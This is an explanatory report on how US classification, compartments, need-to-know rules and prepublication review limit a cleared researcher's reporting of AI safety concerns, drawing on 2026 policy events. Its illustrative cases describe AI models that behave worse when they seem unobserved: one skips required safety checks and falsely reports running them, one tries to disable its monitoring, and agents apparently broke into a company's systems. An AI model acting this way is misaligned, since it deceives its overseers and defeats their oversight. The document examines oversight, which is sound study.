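# How national-security classification limits the reporting of AI safety concerns

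## What do classification and clearances require of staff?

National-security classification is the system by which a government marks information as damaging if disclosed and restricts it to people it has approved. Staff of a secret program may discuss their work only with certain people, and there is no general exception for warning that the work is dangerous. If a government ran an advanced AI project, took one over or classified its results, the project's researchers would come under the same rules. They could then lawfully share a safety concern with far fewer people. A safety concern here means a belief, based on evidence, that an AI system or the way it is developed may cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

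In the United States, Congress has legislated on parts of classification policy, but presidents have more regularly set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. President Obama (2009) set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526*. A successor could replace them by issuing a new order, as Obama did with a 1995 order. A notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, sets appeal procedures under Obama's order and shows that it was still in force in August 2026.

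### How information becomes secret

An official may classify information for the first time only under four conditions. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must fall into one of eight subject areas, which include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

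Officials choose a classification level by the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". They are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they are in doubt between two.

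Few people hold this power. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads, officials the president designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate it in writing. An August 2026 Air Force notice put the number of military officials with the authority in the hundreds, according to *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a trade-press article from ExecutiveGov.

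Staff who lack the authority to make original classification decisions must apply the decisions others have made. The order calls this derivative classification. For example, an email that summarizes a Secret test report is also Secret, even if it paraphrases the report, and the engineer who writes it must carry over the report's markings. If the email draws on several reports, it stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them, which is commonly 10 years from the original decision and can be as long as 25. Staff often work from a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that are classified and at what level. The official who approves the guide must either be responsible for the program or information it covers or run the agency's classification system. So the person who decides whether a fact about a program's failings is classified may well be the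 person in charge of the program.

Unclassified facts can become classified when combined, if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. Leaked information stays classified, so cleared staff are not allowed to confirm a secret even after reading it in a newspaper.

Staff may have to keep a finding secret before anyone has classified it. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526, a government contractor's employee who produces information that he or she believes needs classification must protect it as though it were classified and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

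### Who may hear a secret

People may receive classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. "Security clearance" usually refers to the finding of eligibility.

Need to know limits access more than clearance does, and outsiders tend to underrate it. Obama's executive order on classification defines it as a determination, within the executive branch, that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. Expertise or concern alone does not satisfy that test. A Top Secret clearance means that the government would trust its holder with Top Secret material if a job required it, but most of that material stays closed to any given holder.

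A compartment is a restricted subset of classified information to which an agency must admit each person separately, whatever clearance that person holds. Intelligence agencies call this sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. A special access program similarly restricts access to a particular class of secrets, with safeguards beyond the normal ones for their classification level. Only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the heads of the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State departments, or their principal deputies may create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. They must find either that the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary access rules will not protect it, or that a statute requires the program. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may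 also limit oversight by allowing access to only one person at ISOO, its director.

Two engineers with Top Secret clearances can work on the same corridor and still be barred from sharing what they know. Suppose one works in a compartment that covers a satellite's heat sensor, and the other, in a different compartment, writes software that turns sensor readings into missile warnings. The first engineer discovers that sunlight at a certain angle makes the sensor register heat that isn't there. Her colleague badly needs this fact, but she isn't allowed to tell him, and she might not even know he needs it. She can take the problem to a supervisor with access to both compartments, or ask someone with the authority to give her colleague access to hers. If that supervisor thinks the fault is minor, the two engineers never discuss it.

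In an emergency, an agency head or a designee may authorize disclosure under the order to people who would not otherwise qualify, either to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. The employee who sees the threat cannot make that decision.

Staff who break these rules, even through negligence, can lose their careers without a trial. The listed sanctions range from a reprimand to suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access, and they apply to contractors as well as officials. Violators can also face criminal charges.

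### The promise that outlasts the job

People with access to ordinary classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF-312). If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must confirm with an authorized official that it is not before disclosing it. People given access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also sign Form 4414, which restricts publication more. They agree to submit for review anything they plan to publish, including novels, if it contains or purports to contain SCI, if it describes activities that produce or relate to SCI, or if they have reason to believe it derives from SCI.

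This duty to submit writings before publishing them is called prepublication review, and it lasts for life. Agencies have extended it well beyond the wording of the forms, according to Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, an analysis of a 2024 reform. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asked for everything intended for publication that discussed the office, the intelligence agencies or "national security". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) applies the duty to current and former military, civilian and contractor staff, according to DIA's *PrePublication Review*.

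The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) gave the government a strong way to enforce the duty to submit writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise to publish nothing about the agency without its prior approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it. The government sued him but did not claim, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained classified information.

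The Court still ruled against Snepp, holding that he had breached his agreement whether or not the book contained secrets, because he had promised to let the CIA check. The majority reasoned that a former agent relying on his own judgment might reveal something whose importance only the agency could see. The CIA's director had also testified that books like Snepp's had led foreign sources to stop cooperating. As the remedy, the Court imposed a constructive trust, under which a person who profits from a breach of trust holds the profits for the party he wronged. All of Snepp's earnings from the book, including about $60,000 in advances he had already received, went to the government, and an injunction required him to submit his future writings for review.

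Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens argued that the contract existed to protect classified information, and that the government had conceded this interest suffered no harm. He also objected that no statute authorized such a remedy and that the Court had decided a novel question summarily. The majority answered the first point by arguing that the government might have to reveal more secrets to prove real damage at trial, so a remedy that depended on such proof would deter nobody. That is a serious argument, but it also means that an author can lose everything a book earns even if it exposed no secrets. The majority added that if the CIA and an author cannot agree on cuts, the CIA has to go to court to stop publication. An author who submits a manuscript for review therefore keeps some leverage, provided the agency responds.

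Prepublication review is often slow. Just Security reports that reviews of book manuscripts can take years, though the policies envision 30 days, and that agencies face no consequences for being late. Authors have also complained that reviewers objected to material that was merely embarrassing. When John Bolton, a former national security advisor, submitted his memoir, a career reviewer concluded after hundreds of hours of work that it no longer contained classified information. Officials at the National Security Council and in the White House Counsel's Office told her not to issue a final decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such reviews started the review over.

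The 2024 reform, Intelligence Community Directive 711, was the first prepublication review guidance to cover all the intelligence agencies. It narrows the submission requirement to material that "a fully-informed person" with access to classified intelligence might reasonably think contains or derives from such intelligence. ODNI's later clarification, *ICD 711 Prepublication Reviews*, notes that some readers thought the phrase required authors to submit everything, because no author is fully informed. The first Just Security analysis interprets the phrase more charitably, as describing someone who knows the contents of the material he or she had access to. The directive also bars intelligence agencies from punishing authors who publish what the agencies approved, although the Justice Department can still prosecute them.

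The directive changed little about timing. Agencies must "strive" to finish within 30 business days, or 90 days for long works, but there is no upper limit if they fail. Delay is more serious for a warning about a system that goes into service next month than for a memoir, because a long wait can amount to a refusal. Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*, a more hostile assessment, calls the directive a missed opportunity in a system that covers millions of current and former employees.

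### Restricted Data

Nuclear-weapons information falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's category of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an authorized official classifies it. Nobody has to describe the damage that disclosing Restricted Data would do.

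The rule on Restricted Data rests on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, so a president cannot abolish it by executive order. Obama's executive order on classification expressly leaves Restricted Data to the Act. The government has also read the Act as covering work by private people who never had access to a government secret, though the courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows that.

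### The ban on classifying to conceal

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. On paper, staff can act on this rule, because the order says that authorized holders who believe in good faith that a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must offer them an impartial reviewer and protect them from retribution.

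The first obstacle is the phrase "in order to", which makes the ban depend on an official's motive, when an official may have several. A report that a radar fails in heavy rain embarrasses the company that built it, but would also help an enemy choose when to attack. An official who classifies the report can truthfully cite that risk. A challenger would have to show that disclosure would not cause the claimed damage, usually with access to only one compartment and against people who have access to more information.

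Enforcement is also entirely internal. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An official who classifies improperly faces the same range of sanctions as one who leaks, but ISOO can only report a violation to the agency, whose leadership decides what to do. The challenge procedure does not cover manuscripts in prepublication review.

A challenger who loses inside the agency can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from State, Defense, Justice, the National Archives, ODNI and the National Security Advisor's staff. If the panel sides with the challenger, the agency head may appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. In August 2026 the panel had over 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming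 the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The backlog gives a decent idea of how long staff might wait, but not of how often they object, because it also includes requests from the public. New procedures let the panel send overdue declassification requests back to the agency, which then has up to another year to decide.

### Wrongdoing, danger and disagreement

People inside a secret program may want to report different kinds of concerns. One is wrongdoing, such as a manager altering test results before they go to Congress. Whoever receives that report can compare what happened with a rule. Another is danger that involves no lawbreaking. For example, a model under test might try to switch off its own monitoring, and the project might deploy it anyway because no rule forbids that. A third is technical disagreement. Two competent teams might look at the same test,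 and one might conclude that the model hid what it could do while the other concludes that the test was badly designed. Nobody has lied or broken a rule in that case, but one team is wrong, and knowing which one may matter a great deal.

AI safety concerns often involve danger without lawbreaking, or technical disagreement. Evidence about how a model will behave outside a test is usually ambiguous, and few binding rules set a limit on acceptable risk. The ban on classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, does not mention danger and helps little with either kind of concern. A correct finding that a powerful system has a serious flaw is also, quite plausibly, information about the vulnerabilities of a system, which an honest official may classify for good reasons. A researcher who challenged that classification could be right about the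 flaw and still lose the challenge on its merits.

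## How could AI research become classified, and how far has it?

Private companies do most advanced AI research with their own money, and US secrecy law does not automatically cover it. No statute makes a discovery about AI classified as soon as it is made, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear-weapons design. The government can still classify AI work by several legal routes, and by November 2026 it was using contracts, the most ordinary of them. It had also ordered a classified process for testing commercial models and declined to publish the framework under which companies submit those models for review.

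### Government contracts

Obama's executive order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or work done by or for the government, so it does not apply to a model that a company trains and tests for its own purposes. Even if an official found the test results alarming and thought it reckless to publish them, the official would have no power under the order to classify them.

AI research can become classified when a company does secret work under a government contract. The agency tells the company which information is classified and at what level, and both the company and the staff involved need government clearance. If a laboratory adapts its commercial model for an intelligence agency, the agency can classify the adapted version, the data it supplied and the test results. The original model stays unclassified because the company built it for itself. But if a tester finds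 a flaw that both versions share, the agency may be able to classify the finding while the public keeps using the flawed commercial model.

The main limit is that companies can refuse the contract. Obama's order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and President Reagan's 1985 directive calls for federally funded fundamental research to stay unrestricted as far as possible. Lawyers could dispute whether a finding about how models learn to deceive their testers counts as basic science. The First Amendment's protection of free speech gives cleared staff on such a contract little help, because they have signed the kind of agreement that the Supreme Court enforced against Frank Snepp.

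### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to purely private work. The patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes, but they risk up to two years in prison if they disobey it.

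In 1978 the US patent office imposed a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after he and the university protested publicly. The case shows that the Act can cover academic computer science, but AI laboratories can mostly avoid it by keeping a new training method as a trade secret or publishing it instead of applying for a patent. The Act is also poorly suited to suppressing warnings, because a finding that a model behaves dangerously isn't an invention.

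### A Restricted Data law for AI

Congress could pass a law making certain AI research secret from the moment it exists, whoever does it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for such a law. Under their proposal, designated agencies could classify sensitive AI research done outside government, and researchers could publish only what the government had released. They argue that this would need new legislation because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize such major powers before an agency claims them.

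The Atomic Energy Act already covers some AI safety work. The government interprets the Act as applying to private work, so a model's correct answer to a question about nuclear weapon design is arguably Restricted Data. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon therefore needs the government's help to check. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on such tests.

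The government has gone to court once to enforce the Act against a publisher that had never been given access to government secrets. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Energy Department concluded that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop the magazine from printing it.

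Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that he was restraining speech before publication, which American courts almost never allow. But he reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, a worse outcome than wrongly curtailing the magazine's rights. The magazine appealed. Meanwhile a researcher found a report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and in September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

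So no appeals court ever decided whether the government can make a private person's own deductions secret. Warren's ruling binds no other court, but it stopped publication for about six months. If a researcher were trying to warn people about a model due for release in a few weeks, a delay that long would hold back the warning until after the release.

A similar law for AI would probably be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Stopping researchers from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government can show that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Warren was ruling on an article about a hydrogen bomb, whereas an AI paper would usually do harm only after other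 people had taken many further steps, which makes immediacy difficult to prove.

The same analysis suggests that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Courts have left much of this unsettled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged licensing rules that kept him from publishing his encryption software. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that the software was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent.

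If that reading is right, a law that restricted access to model weights would survive a court challenge more easily than one that censored papers, and a plain warning would be the hardest to restrain. A researcher can usually say that a model sabotages its own monitoring without explaining how to build the model. Legal protection for such warnings is strongest for people who have never signed a secrecy agreement, but they are also the least likely to have seen the evidence.

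### Compulsion and takeover

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and to perform them ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

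The Act contains no general power to classify a company's research. It could lead to classification indirectly, because a laboratory performing a compelled contract would be producing information for the government, and officials could then classify the results in the ordinary way. It is less clear how much the Act can compel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to drop safeguards on military uses of its models. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, which left that use of the Act untested.

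Taking over a laboratory outright would be harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A forced nationalization would probably need a new statute, and the Constitution would require compensation. These obstacles would matter much less if the owners agreed to the takeover.

### Export controls

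In June 2026 the government restricted two Anthropic models without classifying anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on June 12 that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In the letter, he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and called the response disproportionate.

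Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The directive therefore barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The company shut the models off for every customer rather than try to sort customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law-firm note, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

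The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said in a post that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Nobody needed a clearance and no information became classified, but a foreign researcher in the middle of a safety test could have lost the right to use the model overnight. Of all the routes, export controls are the one the government has shown it can use within a day against a commercial model that a company built for itself.

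### What existed by late 2026

Commercial models already run on classified networks. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for national-security customers and said that agencies working at the highest levels of secrecy were already using them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Under these contracts, the government can classify what its staff and contractors learn about the models on those networks, but the companies' own research stays unclassified.

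President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build a shared Energy Department platform for scientific AI. The platform is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models, partly through agreements with private companies. Trump's order requires it to meet applicable classification rules. The mission's stated purpose is to accelerate science, and it is not a secret project to build the most advanced model. But it brings AI companies into closer partnership with the department that administers Restricted Data.

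AI testing became more secret under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements.

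The order makes participation voluntary and bars any reading of it that would authorize mandatory licensing. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model deceives its overseers would not obviously fall within it. Although the government does not produce the models, it produces the test results and can classify them. It shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. A company's safety staff could therefore learn that the government considers their model dangerous without learning why.

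The framework for this voluntary review was due by August 1, but that date passed without an announcement. A few days later, officials briefed companies at the White House. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reported that the meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and that the review would apply only to "closed" models, which the public cannot download. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials said at the meeting that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

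Classifying a document, rather than just keeping it private, raises the penalty for leaking it. Employees without a clearance who break a company's nondisclosure terms would ordinarily face dismissal or a lawsuit, whereas leaking a classified test result could mean prison. The difference hardly matters to outsiders, because the public cannot see what the government tests for in either case. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

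Semafor's opinion column *View* concedes that nobody would trust secret tests for drugs or cars, but argues that the government does not yet have a real safety test to hide. It says the process mainly gives officials an early look at coming cyber capabilities, which they have reason to keep private. That seems a plausible reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret, but a weaker one for withholding procedural rules, such as how long a review takes or whether a developer can appeal.

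In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency also wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told the executive branch to use for AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on November 24 that the Pentagon had renamed its own AI office to match, and that outside experts urged it to resume sharing the kind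 of information it used to publish. Both November stories suggest that less of what the government learns about AI will reach the public, though neither describes a new classification rule.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The NSA is also a member, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of a charter that Politico obtained.

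The force has 120 days to report to the president, so its deadline is around the start of February 2027. Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force will also review existing channels for such reports and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Wiles can extend the force's term or transfer its functions to an agency.

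Clayton has called incident reporting and response a central priority. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in an October 17 interview, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which coordinates AI enforcement and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

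Mandatory incident reporting could do real good because companies could no longer choose to stay silent about a breach. But the duty under discussion would fall on companies and cover events such as a hack or a bypassed safeguard. An engineer who believes the next model will be dangerous has no incident to report, and the employer may disagree. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the system also makes the government's analysis of these reports more likely to be classified, even when the companies' reports start out unclassified.

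### Proposals for a government AI project

Several larger changes remained proposals. In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies, though their size and the companies involved were still unclear (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). One version would have OpenAI donate shares to a fund for the public. A minority stake would not make the company's research government property, because shareholders do not own a company's information. A controlling stake is a harder case, because a government that ran the company might claim control of its information, which Obama's order defines as an agency's authority to regulate access to it.

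In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking). It proposed long-term contracts with leading AI and data-center companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act system for the supplies they need. The recommendation did not specify what staff could say about the program's dangers, or to whom.

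*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is part forecast and part advocacy. He predicted that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps working with the government much as defense contractors do, and the core researchers to move into a secure facility.

As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that the government had started such a project. The lack of signs is weaker evidence here than for an ordinary program, because special access programs are designed partly to keep their own existence secret. Still, the steps made public so far leave the companies in charge of their research.

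A single project would also make most of the contested legal routes unnecessary. Its researchers would work for the government or under contract to it, so officials could classify their results under the existing executive order, without a new secrecy law from Congress or a court ruling on the question left unresolved in *The Progressive*.

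## What could a cleared AI safety researcher no longer say?

A hypothetical evaluator on a classified AI project tests each model before the project trains the next one. She finds that one model behaves worse when it appears to believe nobody is observing it. The model runs the safety checks its instructions require when the test environment contains obvious signs of monitoring, but when she removes those signs, it often skips the checks and reports that it ran them.

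Her manager disputes the result, pointing out that the unmonitored tasks were also longer and that models make more mistakes on long tasks. He may be right. She could find out by rerunning the tests with tasks of equal length, but the next training run begins in two weeks and he won't give her the computing time.

Nobody in the invented evaluator example has broken a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. The evaluator has even less wrongdoing to report, because her manager read ambiguous evidence differently than she did and didn't breach a policy.

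Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that technical staff on a government-run project, such as a cleared safety researcher, would be the first to know about a new danger. Whether anyone else learns of it in time depends on whom she is allowed to tell within two weeks.

### The people she might tell

The rules on who may hear classified information are the same whether the researcher works for the government or a contractor. Few of the steps below have a deadline, so most of the delays are rough estimates.

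| Audience | May she share the classified finding? | Condition | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in another compartment | Only with permission | An official admits him to her compartment, or a supervisor with access to both passes the finding on | Days to weeks |
| Second laboratory | Only with permission | The laboratory and its staff have clearances, and the agency decides that they need the finding | Weeks, or months if they lack clearances |
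| University expert | Usually not | Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need to know | Weeks if already cleared, otherwise months |
| Private lawyer | Not without approval | The agency authorizes the lawyer to hear the classified facts | Weeks to months |
| Member of Congress | Yes, through certain channels | The complaint fits a legal category and goes to an authorized recipient, usually on an intelligence committee | Up to three weeks by the main intelligence route |
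| That member's staff | Only some of them | Clearance and need to know | The same, or months for a new clearance |
| Government testing institute | Only with permission | The agency brings the institute's cleared evaluators into the project | Days if they already work on it, otherwise weeks |
| Journalist | No | She may share only unclassified information, and must submit related writing for review first | At least 30 business days is common for review, with no upper limit |

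The need-to-know rule would exclude even a professor who has a Top Secret clearance and is the foremost expert on deceptive models, until an official decides that the project needs his help. That official may well consult the researcher's manager.

Attorney-client confidentiality doesn't authorize a private lawyer to receive classified information. The researcher can describe her situation without the classified facts, but then the lawyer has to advise her on a disclosure without knowing what she would disclose. The agency's own lawyers may already have access, but they represent the agency.

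Members of Congress don't go through the clearance process, but the staff who usually read the complaints and prepare the questions do. Under the main procedure for intelligence complaints, an inspector general, the official who investigates waste, abuse and illegality inside an agency, has 14 days to assess a complaint. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If both took the full time allowed, the committees would have received her warning a week after the training run started.

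The government's AI testing center at the Commerce Department is probably her best option on technical grounds. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, announced in May 2026 that its agreements with AI companies support testing in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers often give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The center's staff could plausibly rerun her tests, but she can't send them the results on her own initiative.

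If they confirmed her finding, the public probably wouldn't hear about it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reports that administration officials told the center in June to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order on classified testing. The center kept testing internally. By November it still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. A private assessment could still persuade the project to postpone its training run. But if the project's leaders ignored it, nobody outside government would know to question them.

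### Nobody sees the whole pattern

Suppose an engineer in another compartment has noticed that the same model writes less secure code when he removes the timestamps from its files. He assumes the missing timestamps confuse it, but the evaluator would suspect that the model treats timestamps as a sign of monitoring. A busy manager can reasonably dismiss either observation alone, but together they are decent evidence of a pattern. Because of the compartments, neither person knows that the other has anything to compare.

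Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project give each safety research approach its own team and have the teams meet regularly to discuss results. If the project put each team in a separate compartment, they couldn't discuss the results they most needed to compare. The project could put all its safety staff in one broad compartment instead, but then a single spy or careless employee could expose much more.

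People can miss patterns even when information isn't compartmented. OpenAI missed one in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents were responsible. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's staff could at least review the evidence together once they knew what to look for.

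### Critics cannot repeat the test

An experiment could probably settle the disagreement between the evaluator and her manager. If the model were public, a university group that doubted her result could match the task lengths and run the comparison itself. Nobody can do that with a secret model without the project's permission, so the manager's explanation prevails if he declines to test it.

Outsiders need a lot of access to check a finding like hers. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A redacted summary wouldn't let them do any of this.

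Cleared outsiders could do some of the checking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the government's classified testing process because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. She argues that they have no stake in the result because they don't depend on money from AI developers. That argument is good when the developer is a private company, but it is weaker for a government-run project, because the government would be the developer and also funds the centers.

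A 2026 test gave outsiders an example of this problem. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an anonymous official later said that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean that it could exploit them in that time.

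The two accounts differ roughly as breaking into a network differs from finding a vulnerability in it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public could not tell which account was right. There are good reasons not to publish a list of vulnerabilities in classified networks, but secrecy can leave a mistaken, alarming claim uncorrected as easily as it can suppress a valid one.

### Those who control access choose the audience

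If the evaluator's manager briefs the project's leaders, he decides whether to bring her along. The leaders decide which outside experts to consult. Even if they act in good faith, the audience can end up lopsided, because the quickest people to consult are those who already have access, and they are likely to have helped shape the project. An expert who thinks the approach is dangerous has probably never applied for a clearance.

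Officials can also release a reassuring result and keep a worrying one classified. People who read that a model passed nine safety tests can't know that it failed a tenth, and staff who know about the tenth aren't allowed to correct the impression.

The government has already been selective about who sees its unpublished framework for testing AI models. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

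### Staff stay silent because they can't tell where the line is

The evaluator's opinion that the world should develop AI more slowly is almost certainly unclassified. If she said publicly that the model she tests behaves differently when it seems to think it is unobserved, that statement would almost certainly be classified. It is harder to judge whether she could say that some models do this. Researchers have published that finding about commercial systems, but when a person with her job repeats it, a listener may take it as confirmation of what she has seen at work.

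The limits on what a cleared researcher can say may depend on a classification guide whose wording is secret. If she asks an official, as her nondisclosure agreement requires, she also reveals to the project that she is thinking of speaking, which she may not want her manager to know during a dispute.

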